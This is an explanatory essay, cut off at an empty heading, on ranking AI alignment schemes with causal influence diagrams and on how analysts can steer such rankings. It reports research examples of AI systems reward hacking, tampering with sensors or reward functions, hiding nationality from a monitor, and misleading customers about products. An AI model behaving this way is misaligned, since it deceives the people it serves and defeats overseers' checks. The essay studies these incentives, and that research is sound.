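# How the choice of causal diagrams and rival schemes can steer a comparison of AI alignment schemes

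## Alignment schemes, causal diagrams and combined rankings

An alignment scheme is a way of training or deploying an AI system that its designers hope will make the system act as they intend. One scheme rewards a system for answers that human raters like. Another has two systems argue before a human judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven such schemes in prose. For each one, Hubinger asked whether the training goal was right, whether training would produce a system with that goal, and whether the result could compete with less cautious methods.

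Prose comparisons of alignment schemes are hard to check because each scheme has its own concepts and assumptions. Some researchers therefore draw the schemes as causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect where some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent what it is rewarded for. An analyst can work out from the graph alone which parts of the world the agent might gain by influencing. A scheme has a problem if the agent might gain by influencing the beliefs of the person who rates it.

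A scheme can look safe under one causal diagram and unsafe under another, and people disagree about which diagram is right. A careful analyst would rank the schemes under several diagrams and combine the rankings into one verdict. Each step involves choices that a person can use to favor a particular scheme.

### What a causal influence diagram contains

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise, such as its reward. Every other node stands for some fact about the world and is called a structure node or chance node. An arrow from one node to another means a change in the first could change the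 second.

Arrows into a decision node are called information links because they show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The agent's choice can depend only on those observations and on chance.

The running example is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The user's opinion sits between the two, since the posts can shift it and it affects what the user clicks on. The algorithm also has a model of the user's original opinions, and an information link runs from that model to the decision. The designers want the algorithm to show posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want it to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising posts that make the user angrier.

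A missing arrow in a causal diagram matters as much as one that is drawn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node. The paper uses diagrams like this one to prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

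A graph of this kind contains no numbers. To calculate what an agent would do, an analyst has to add the values each node can take, how each node depends on the nodes that point to it, and the probabilities of whatever the graph leaves out. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. In such a model, an optimal policy is a decision rule that maximizes expected total utility. Infinitely many models fit any one graph, which greatly affects what the graph can prove.

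Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues later used them in AI safety to predict the behaviour of trained systems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the method and lists earlier applications to reward tampering, deception, manipulation and recommenders that polarise their users.

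### The path test

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it has an incentive to influence X because doing so changes its reward. The formal definition uses a hypothetical. Take a model, an optimal policy and a set of observations *o*. Now suppose that X alone takes the value it would have had under some decision *d*, while the agent's actual choice still determines everything else that does not depend on X. Write U for the total utility and U(X_d) for the utility in this hypothetical. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

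E[ U(X_d) | *o* ] ≠ E[ U | *o* ].

In words, the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its expected utility, separately from anything else its decision does.

Checking directly for an instrumental control incentive requires all the model's numbers, but the graph alone is enough to tell whether one is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that **a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node.** If no such path exists, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so swapping in the hypothetical value of X does not change the utility. Conversely, they show how to construct, for any graph with such a path, a model in which the incentive appears.

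In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from the posts through the user's opinion to the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence that opinion. It admits no incentive to influence the user's *original* opinion, because no path leads there from the decision, even though changing that opinion might increase the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues redesign the system to earn reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path through the user's opinion but keeps the path from posts to predicted clicks, so the system still has an incentive to show posts the user would like. The fix works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its predictions reflected the effects of earlier posts on the user, the problem would return.

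Saying that a graph "admits" an incentive means only that at least one set of numbers compatible with the graph produces it. As an invented example, suppose a polarising post makes the user angry and a calm post does not. If angry users click 80% of the time and calm users 50%, the recommender has a strong incentive to make people angry. If the figures are 51% and 50%, the incentive is slight, and if both are 50%, there is none. The graph and the result of the path test are the same in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues note that their results do not help with comparing the strength of incentives.

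If the graph is correct, a missing path rules out an incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, concede that graphs can overestimate incentives for this reason. They expect that an existing theorem about ordinary causal graphs could be adapted to show that almost every set of numbers produces the incentive a graph permits. That would help less than it seems to, because a nonzero incentive can still be too small to matter.

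Ranking schemes this way has two other limits. The definition ignores side effects. An agent may damage something it has no incentive to influence because its best policy happens to affect it. The theory also assumes that agents optimise perfectly. Real systems do not, but the theory may be a reasonable guide to how they will behave as they become more capable.

### Schemes drawn in one notation

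In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) applied the notation to most of the schemes then under discussion. They drew ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They also drew reward modelling, several other schemes, and debate, which has two systems and a judge.

The common notation shows differences that the original descriptions hide. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning both aim to make an agent learn what a human wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends directly on the human's preferences, which the agent has to infer by watching the human. In reward modelling, the preferences affect the reward only through feedback data, which a person produces after seeing what the agent did. If a single early action is treated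 as the decision, a path runs from that action through the feedback to later rewards, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence the feedback. The path test needs more care for debate, because the diagram has two agents and the theorem covers a single decision.

The 2019 paper compares these schemes without ranking them, but it does show one scheme getting different results under different diagrams. In this scheme, a system earns reward for correct answers. If the right answer is already fixed, as it is when a program checks a mathematical proof, the diagram has no arrow from the system's answer to the state of the world. If the system predicts next week's share price and traders read the answer, the diagram includes that arrow, so a path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. A forecast of collapse could frighten investors and cause the collapse, and the system would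 then be rewarded for being right.

A rival scheme, the counterfactual oracle, removes the path. In the version that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse, a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is zero whatever the answer is; otherwise, the system earns reward for accuracy. The system can therefore earn reward only when it has no means of influencing the world through its answer. The path test favours the oracle if answers can affect the world, and gives no reason to prefer either scheme if they cannot. A third diagram might include an arrow from the answer to the machine that does the scoring, in case a clever answer can corrupt it, and both schemes would then have a problem.

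### Ordinary reinforcement learning against MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit comparison of two schemes by the path test. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, so the agent can learn to take an action now because it increases reward many steps later. This allows multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through a sequence of steps its designers would not want. Under MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the agent learns only from the reward for its current step. To keep the agent from being too short-sighted to be useful, an overseer adds an approval reward based on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task.

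Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an agent taking action a_i at step i of a task with T steps. The action leads to a state s_i, and the state leads to an immediate reward and, under MONA, to an approval reward. The theorem gives each agent's control incentives:

| | Current state and rewards | Later states and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | incentive | incentive |
| MONA | incentive | no incentive |

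The proof applies the path test directly. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from the action to the current state, through each later state, and from any of those states to its reward. In the MONA diagram, neither the later rewards nor anything beyond them is a utility node for the current action, so no path through the later states reaches one.

Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent "has" these incentives, but their test shows only that the diagram allows them. The theorem is therefore firmer where it favours MONA, because the incentives it rules out are absent whatever numbers one puts into the graph, while the ordinary agent's incentives might be large or negligible. The theorem does not rule out a MONA agent's incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well, and many designers would count this against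 MONA. MONA beats ordinary reinforcement learning if an analyst's list of unwanted variables contains later states of the world, but it may do worse than a scheme with automatic rewards and no rater if the list contains only the rater's present beliefs.

The experiments in the same paper are consistent with the theorem. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned high reward even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary,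 which a monitor failed to catch. The MONA version did not learn to do this.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from neural-network runs released by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best run with a learned overseer still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. The low figure may reflect too little training, since Heath's runs lasted at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

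Farquhar and colleagues built these environments to make multi-step cheating possible and easy to see, so they are weak evidence about how often it would occur elsewhere. The cheating returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the loan task and checking how well it did. The causal diagram for this version of MONA has an arrow from later outcomes to the current approval, which reopens the paths through the future. Whether that arrow belongs in a diagram of MONA depends on how the overseer forms a judgement, which developers may not know.

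### Diagrams as voters

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues recognized that the correct graph may be uncertain and suggested in passing that the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures. They did not say what to do when different structures lead to different conclusions. One natural answer comes from voting theory. It treats each diagram, which is a rival hypothesis about how the world works, as a voter and each scheme as a candidate.

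In practice the analyst first fixes a hypothesis about the world: whether answers move markets, say, or whether a rater sees outcomes before rating. Each scheme then supplies its own decision, its own reward and its own information links. One "diagram" in this sense is strictly a small family of graphs, one for each scheme, with the same assumptions about the world behind them all. The analyst lists the unwanted variables, applies the path test to each and counts how many the agent may have an incentive to influence. The scheme with the lowest count comes first under that diagram. Repeating this for every diagram gives a list of rankings, called the profile, and a combining rule turns the profile into a verdict. Six rules are worth knowing:

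- **Pairwise majority.** One scheme beats another if it ranks higher in more of the diagrams.
- **Borda count.** A scheme gets one point for every scheme ranked below it in each diagram, and the highest total wins.
- **Plurality.** The scheme that comes first in the most diagrams wins.
- **Total count.** The analyst adds up each scheme's unwanted incentives over all the diagrams, and the lowest total wins.
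- **Worst case.** Each scheme's score is the number of unwanted incentives it has in its worst diagram, and the lowest score wins.
- **Unanimity.** One scheme stands above another only if it ranks higher in every diagram; otherwise the pair stays undecided.

Pairwise majority and the Borda count go back to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century, and *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) traces much of later voting theory to the difference between them. The two rules can disagree even when there are few voters and options. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two and has the most first places, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. A unanimity rule would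 settle only that red ranks above green. If five causal diagrams produced these rankings of three alignment schemes, the choice of rule would decide which scheme an organisation adopts. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 implies that no rule avoids every difficulty of this kind.

The analogy between diagrams and voters is weak because a person's preference counts in an election simply by being theirs, while a diagram is a claim about the world and may be false. Two diagrams that differ only in trivial ways also do not deserve two votes. Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they treat rival moral theories as voters to decide how to act when unsure which theory is true.

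As of December 2026, repeated searches have found no published study that ranks alignment schemes under several causal influence diagrams and combines the rankings. In related work, *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) combines rankings of language models with the Borda count and similar rules, but the voters are evaluators rather than causal diagrams. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) apply voting theory to alignment, but they use it to reconcile people's preferences. The evidence on how a comparison across diagrams could go wrong therefore comes from theorems, constructed examples and ranking exercises of a similar kind.

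Call a person or organisation that wants a particular scheme to win a proponent. The procedure leaves a proponent five choices:

1. how to draw each diagram, since the modeller has some freedom over which variables to include, merge or split;
2. which diagrams count;
3. which rival schemes enter the comparison (the menu);
4. the order in which the schemes meet, if the comparison goes pair by pair;
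5. the combining rule.

Steering the verdict through the first two is profile manipulation, and steering it through the menu or the order is agenda manipulation. A proponent can do either without saying anything false about a scheme and without bad intentions, because the people who understand a scheme well enough to draw it are often its inventors. In the MONA comparison, for example, Farquhar and colleagues drew the diagrams for both their own method and its rival.

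## A worked comparison of three schemes under five diagrams

The comparison below is a constructed example. No developer has run it, and its five diagrams are not taken from any published source. But the arrows that differ between the diagrams represent questions that researchers have studied and answered in different ways.

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to run a treatment plant. The agent writes operating plans and carries them out. The company is considering three alignment schemes:

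- **Scheme A** rewards an overseer's approval. An engineer, who is the rater, reads the agent's plans and scores them.
- **Scheme O** rewards a measured outcome. A device measures the purity of the water, and its reading sets the reward.
- **Scheme F** rewards the score of a separately trained predictor. The company trains a model to predict how engineers would rate a plan, and the model's score is the reward.

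Scheme A takes its source of reward from MONA. Scheme O is ordinary reinforcement learning on a result. Scheme F follows the recommender that Everitt and colleagues redesigned to earn reward for predicted clicks. It also resembles training chatbots with reward models, which are learned predictors of human ratings.

The path test covers only diagrams with a single decision, but running a treatment plant takes thousands. Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing a policy can count as one decision, so each diagram here has one decision node, which stands for the agent's policy over the whole training run. MONA's advantage comes from training on one step at a time, which a single node for the whole run cannot show, so Scheme A models only part of MONA.

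### Four disputed links

Everyone in the example agrees that the agent's plans affect the engineer's approval and the predictor's score, and that its actions affect the water and so the reading. They disagree about four other links:

- **e1:** the agent's action changes the rater's beliefs.
- **e2:** the action alters the condition of the measuring device.
- **e3:** the device's reading reaches the overseer before approval.
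- **e4:** the agent's outputs reach the predictor's training data.

The best evidence for e1 comes from chatbots. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. When the reward came from ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true utility fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The paper's explanation is that raters score the outcome they expect, and the conversation has just shaped that expectation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that raters like. More than 80% of answers then received the top rating, a 48% increase, but unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language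 also became more common in a shopping benchmark.

The customers in Liang and colleagues' work had to rely on the assistant for the facts, which comes close to assuming e1. An engineer with independent laboratory results would be harder to mislead. The link disappears if the approval comes from a hand-coded rule, one of the options Farquhar and colleagues list. They also mention letting the agent explain why its action is good before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

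For e2, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a path from the action to the reward through the relationship between the world and what a sensor shows. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its own view. A change to the relationship counts as tampering only when it pushes the relationship outside its intended range, so an agent that merely turns its head has not tampered with its camera. The link clearly holds for the box-pushing agent that learned to block the camera. Heath reports that, with ordinary training, that agent did the task as intended only 7.7% of the time.

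Some designers have tried to remove e2. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs the agent's code under an account that cannot write to the reward file, and stops the agent's processes before computing the reward. On tasks that reward faster code, the graders use their own timing tools, built so that the agent cannot change what they measure. The designers also attacked their own graders during development. These measures are a good reason to leave e2 out of a diagram of that benchmark today. However, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. A sensor in a water pipe is also probably harder to isolate than a file.

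The third link is partly up to the developer, and the published advice conflicts. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to approve a plan based on whether it seems good, without observing its results. They rank six ways of producing approval roughly by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and asks whether the agent's action would help. In the least safe, the overseer lets the whole task play out and scores the real result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Heath's short runs did not settle whether safety decreases in this order.

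Liang and colleagues recommend showing raters the consequences before they give a rating, so that they don't have to rely on a forecast that the agent could distort. In their shopping experiments, this made true utility rise during training. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight may help against deception in a single step but leaves room for cheating that takes several steps. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Liang and colleagues' consequences come from a simulation that can run without access to the assistant's answer. The assistant therefore has no device to tamper with, whereas an agent might tamper with a real gauge that an engineer checks.

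A developer can also rule out e3 by collecting approval before the agent acts. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe an agent that sends each proposed action to a supervisor and waits for a score. Even a proposal to tamper then receives an honest score, because no tampering has happened yet. Waiting for a person at every step is impractical, so they developed a substitute. Let δ(s, a) be the supervisor's true approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds to the score. An agent that receives scores for the actions it takes learns to maximise

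δ(s, a) + E[ c | s, a ],

which favours tampering if *c* is large. Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks about another, which it draws independently. The value of *c* then has nothing to do with the action under review, and the agent learns to maximise δ(s, a) alone. The proof assumes that tampering raises every score in a given situation by the same amount. It does not cover an agent that can raise the scores of particular actions.

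Whether e4 is present depends on how often the company retrains its predictor. In the simplest form of RLHF, developers collect ratings once and never update the predictor, so e4 is absent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a version in which developers repeatedly collect ratings of the latest model's outputs and train a new predictor on them, so e4 is present. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of reward modelling also contains e4, since the agent's actions affect the feedback.

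Developers have a good reason to accept e4. A model trained against a fixed predictor drifts towards outputs unlike any the predictor has seen, where the predictor's scores are unreliable. Wolf and colleagues found that this problem shrank over four rounds of retraining, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, though some of it remained. Their experiments used small models, with a larger model in place of human raters. They also held the predictor fixed within each round, so an agent could gain by shaping the next predictor only if its training rewarded it across rounds. Using a single decision node for the whole run assumes that training rewards the agent in this way.

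The path test misses a risk in F. Without e4, the agent cannot change the predictor, so the test detects no incentive to influence it. But the agent can still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, which persist because nobody updates the predictor.

### Unwanted variables and the ranking rule

The company treats four variables as seriously unwanted: the rater's beliefs, the device's condition, the predictor's training data and the predictor itself. The device's reading is not on the list, because cleaner water is supposed to change it.

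Output length, here the length of a plan, is a minor unwanted variable, and the example assumes that only F's reward depends on it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give some grounds for including it. They tested whether five reward models scored a correct answer to a mathematics question above a wrong one, using a short and a long version of each correct answer. Length affected the scores of all five, though it should have made no difference. An older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores. Calling length minor is a judgement, since some of these models scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An engineer might care about length too, which would give A the same minor incentive.

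Under each diagram, the scheme with fewer serious incentives ranks higher. If two schemes tie, the one with fewer minor incentives ranks higher. All serious incentives count equally, because the path test does not measure their strength.

### Tracing the paths

Four links, each present or absent, allow sixteen combinations, and the example uses four of them. An analyst who draws the first diagram, G1, believes that a persuasive plan can mislead the engineer, that the company will retrain the predictor on the agent's plans, that the device is secure, and that the engineer approves plans before any reading arrives. G2 differs from G1 only in that the engineer sees the reading before approving plans. In G3, the engineer can be misled and sees the reading, the agent can reach the device, and the company never retrains the predictor on the agent's plans. G4 contains only the link from the agent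 to the device. G5 rests on the same assumption as G4 but splits the device's condition into two variables, the sensor and the log that stores its measurements, with the sensor affecting the log.

Scheme A has two serious incentives under G3, because two paths lead from the decision to the engineer's approval through unwanted variables:

- decision → rater's beliefs → approval
- decision → device's condition → reading → approval

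The first path needs e1, and the second needs both e2 and e3. Under G2, the engineer still sees the reading, but without e2 the agent can change the reading only by changing the water, so A has one serious incentive. Under G4, the agent can interfere with the device, but the engineer never sees the reading before approving, so the second path stops at the reading and A has no serious incentive.

For F under G1, a single path runs through two serious variables, and another runs through the minor one:

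- decision → training data → predictor → score
- decision → output length → score

The rule counts variables rather than paths, so F has two serious incentives and one minor one. G3, G4 and G5 lack the arrow from the decision to the training data, so F has only the minor incentive under those diagrams.

Scheme O depends only on the device. Under G4 the path is decision → device's condition → reading, and O has one serious incentive. Under G5 the path is decision → sensor → log → reading. The company treats influence on either part of the device as seriously unwanted, so O has two serious incentives. Under G1 and G2 the agent cannot affect the device, so O has none.

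The table gives the number of serious incentives for each scheme. F also has one minor incentive in every row.

| Diagram | Disputed links present | A | O | F | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | e1, e4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | O, A, F |
| G2 | e1, e3, e4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | O, A, F |
| G3 | e1, e2, e3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | F, O, A |
| G4 | e2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, F, O |
| G5 | e2, with the device split into sensor and log | 0 | 2 | 0 | A, F, O |

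Under G4 and G5, A and F are level on serious incentives, and A ranks first only because F's reward depends on output length.

### The baseline verdict

Suppose the company at first considers only A and O and combines the rankings by pairwise majority. O ranks above A under G1, G2 and G3, and A ranks above O under G4 and G5, so O wins by three diagrams to two. A's proponent wants to reverse that result.

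## Drawing a single diagram so that it favours a scheme

A's proponent can reverse that result by changing what is inside the five diagrams, while keeping the same rival and combining rule. Whoever draws a causal influence diagram decides which links to include and which variables get their own node. The analyst then chooses which test to run on the finished graph and which variables to treat as unwanted. Each of these choices can raise or lower a scheme's ranking, and most can be defended in good faith.

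### Which links to include

The path test checks for a directed path from the decision through an unwanted variable to the reward. Adding a link can create such a path but never break one, and the reverse holds for removing a link. So a proponent of a scheme gains by leaving out links that count against it, and a critic by adding them.

In the water company's diagrams, e1 counts only against Scheme A, because only A's reward depends on what the engineer believes. Likewise, e4 counts only against F. The link from the agent to the device, e2, counts against O, and also against A if the engineer sees the reading before approving (e3). A's proponent would like to erase e1 and e3 and keep e2. Erasing e1 and e3 from G3 gives G4, and A moves from last place to first.

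A's proponent can beat O by erasing e1 alone, if they can erase it from every diagram. They might do this by persuading the company that independent laboratory results make it impossible to mislead the engineer. A and O would then tie under G1, G2 and G3, and A would still rank higher under G4 and G5, so O's three-to-two win would become a two-to-nil win for A. O's proponent can reply that the device is sealed and erase e2 instead, which gives O a three-to-nil win.

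Links into the decision do not affect the path test, because a path that leaves the decision cannot return to it. They do matter for the response incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define alongside the instrumental control incentive. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would change its decision after some change in that variable. Designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, for example, so that the agent stops when someone presses it.

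To test for a response incentive on a variable X, the analyst first removes the information link from any observation that is useless to the agent. An observation is useless if it adds no information about the reward beyond what the agent's decision and other observations already provide. A response incentive on X is then possible exactly when a directed path still runs from X to the decision.

The test for response incentives does not have the one-way property. As an invented example, suppose an operator presses a shutdown button when there is a leak, and the agent loses reward if it keeps the plant running during a leak. If the agent cannot see leaks, the button is useful to it, and the diagram admits an incentive to respond to the button. Now suppose the agent gets a leak detector, which adds a link from the leak to the decision. The agent no longer learns anything new from the button,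 so the analyst erases the button's link to the decision and the incentive disappears. An auditor who finds a missing link can therefore tell which way the omission biases the path test, but has to redo the whole analysis to tell which way it biases the test for response incentives.

### An experiment on one link

Evidence can sometimes settle whether an arrow belongs in a diagram. Farquhar and colleagues used a loan task to test whether MONA's diagram should have an arrow from later outcomes to the current approval. They built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A model could therefore get more reward by covertly including nationality in the summary.

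The experiment compared two sources of approval for the summary. In one version, a language model rated it. In the other, a frozen copy of the decision-maker made a decision from the summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. Changing only the nationality on each application, to test whether it influenced the results, made little difference to the agent trained on ratings. But the agent trained on the frozen model's results had learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

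A designer might have expected the frozen model to be safe because it never learns and so the agent cannot coordinate with its future self. A diagram without the arrow from the frozen model's decision to the approval would have supported that view. The missing arrow resembles e3 in the water company example.

The experiment is good evidence that this link can matter. Heath lists approval based on simulated outcomes as future work, so the follow-up in the box-pushing environment does not test the link again.

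### Leaving out and merging variables

A diagram can also hide an incentive by leaving out the variable that an agent might want to influence. The basic diagram of reinforcement learning in Everitt, Kumar and colleagues has nodes for states, actions and rewards, but none for the reward function that determines each reward from the state, because that function is assumed never to change. In reality, a physical system computes the reward, and an agent might be able to alter that system. Their finer diagram adds a node for the reward function at each time step. A path then runs from an action through the later reward function to the later reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to tamper with the function.

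The basic diagram is still accurate in a sense. As the paper points out, the finer diagram can be read as the basic one with its state split in two. The basic diagram already has a path from the action through the state to the reward, but its single state node covers both the work the designers want done and the tampering they fear.

In current-RF optimization, an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent predicts what would follow from different policies and scores the predictions with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. Only the finer diagram gives a reason to prefer this scheme. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and they give different design principles for preventing each. If a diagram has a node for the function but none for the inputs, a scheme that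 prevents only the first kind of tampering looks like a complete solution.

An analyst can omit some variables from a diagram without breaking any rule of causal modelling. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give two conditions for an accurate diagram. A directed path should run from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could change the second, and the graph must not imply that two variables are independent when they are not. If an analyst removes a variable from the middle of a chain and joins its neighbours directly, both conditions still hold for the remaining variables. They did this in their own diagram of reward modelling, which leaves out the reward model for simplicity. They could not have left out the human's preferences in the same way, because those preferences explain why different pieces of feedback agree with one another.

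Treating Scheme F like that would change the verdict on a total count of serious incentives. F's predictor is one of the company's four serious unwanted variables, so leaving it out of G1 and G2 cuts F's serious incentives from two to one under each. With the original diagrams, A, O and F each have four in total. With the predictor left out, F has two and wins outright.

Merging variables helps a proponent when it combines an unwanted variable with a harmless one. The company's list includes the device's condition but not its reading. O's proponent could draw both as a single node called "measurement". If the company accepts that node as harmless, O has no serious incentive under any of the five diagrams.

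A critic can also merge nodes to make a scheme look worse. Suppose the device has a display that the agent can switch off and a sealed sensor that alone determines the reward. A single node for the whole device has an arrow from the decision and an arrow to the reward, so the path test indicates an incentive. With separate nodes for the display and the sensor, no path from the decision to the reward goes through either.

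Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give an example where merging two variables goes wrong. A careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and will start a forest fire on the trip. If a single variable represents a fire in either month, the model implies that a fire prevents the trip and that the trip causes the fire. Separate variables for May and June remove this contradiction. Halpern and Hitchcock advise judging any choice of variables by whether the resulting model makes false or misleading predictions about the effects of interventions. By that standard, a single node for the device is a bad choice, because the model then predicts that switching off the display could change the reward.

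### Splitting variables

Splitting a variable can raise a scheme's count with no change in anyone's beliefs about the world. In G5 the device consists of a sensor and a log. An analyst could equally draw it as one node, or add a third for the transmitter that carries measurements from the sensor to the log. Total serious incentives over the five diagrams then come out as follows:

| How G5 draws the device | A | O | Winner on total count |
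|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 4 | 3 | O |
| Sensor and log | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Sensor, transmitter and log | 4 | 5 | A |

O's proponent would draw one node and A's would draw three. Both drawings represent the same claim, that the agent can change the reading by interfering with the device.

Under G5, A ranks above O in all three rows, because A has no serious incentives and O has at least one. This split therefore doesn't affect a combining rule that uses only the rankings. Other splits can, because the rankings come from counts. Under G1, for example, A has one serious incentive and F has two. If F's proponent splits the rater's beliefs into separate beliefs about purity, cost and safety, A has three and drops below F.

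According to Halpern and Hitchcock, adding a variable along an existing path, as the transmitter does, leaves the basic causal structure alone, but adding variables that create a new path can change what causes what. They also require that the values of different variables not be logically related. For example, a model should not have one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, since nobody could make her say it loudly without making her say it. The sensor and the log meet this requirement because someone could alter the log without altering the sensor. Modelling them separately is therefore legitimate, but it is a mistake to count them as two problems when the company has one worry, about tampering with the device.

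Differences in detail are hard to avoid when the schemes come from different people. After Everitt, Kumar and colleagues put their paper online and asked for comments, one reader objected that each box in a diagram stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes matter far more than the arrows. The reader added that people can divide a system into boxes in different ways, which makes some diagrams impossible to compare, and gave as an example the paper's diagrams of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and of iterated distillation and amplification. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person combines a weaker system's answers to simple questions to train a stronger system on hard ones.

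The authors agreed that they had made choices, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. But they attributed the mismatch to the schemes themselves, which they thought were already very different before anyone drew them. The inventors of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning say roughly that the agent somehow infers what people want from their behaviour, while iterated distillation and amplification comes with a fairly detailed training procedure.

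That reply explains the mismatch, but it makes a ranking by counts harder to defend. A more detailed specification gives the analyst more nodes to draw and more places to find an unwanted incentive, so ranking schemes by their number of unwanted incentives would tend to favour those specified in less detail.

### Choosing the incentive test and the list of unwanted variables

Two analysts with identical diagrams can still disagree if they apply different tests. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) compare the path test with an older test for what they call intervention incentives. Under the older test, an agent has an incentive on a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will, even if it has no way to do so. A chess program would therefore always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Carey and colleagues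 replaced this test because it overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

The older test would change the water company's results considerably. Three of the four disputed links (e1, e2 and e4) concern what the agent can reach, which is irrelevant under the older test. The predictor and its training data affect F's reward in every diagram, so under the older test F always has two serious incentives and comes last in all five diagrams, although the path test puts it first under G3. A critic of F who expects future agents to find ways to reach almost anything could defend the older test as more cautious.

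Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds a test for impact incentives, which cover an agent's tendency to influence a variable even as a side effect. A passes the path test under G4, where the agent can reach the device. But if side effects count, the device may be a problem under A as well as under O, and A may lose its lead under that diagram.

A proponent can also favour a scheme, with less effort, by changing the list of unwanted variables. Striking the rater's beliefs off the list has the same effect on A and O as erasing e1 from every diagram, so A wins two to nil. Erasing e1 requires a claim about the world that someone might check, whereas changing the list requires only a claim about what the company should mind. The proponent could reasonably argue that an engineer who reads a good plan should come away believing it is good, just as the reading should change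 when the water gets cleaner. The reply is that "the rater's beliefs" is a merged variable, covering both true beliefs, which the company wants the agent to produce, and false ones, which it doesn't.

### How far extra variables can move a verdict

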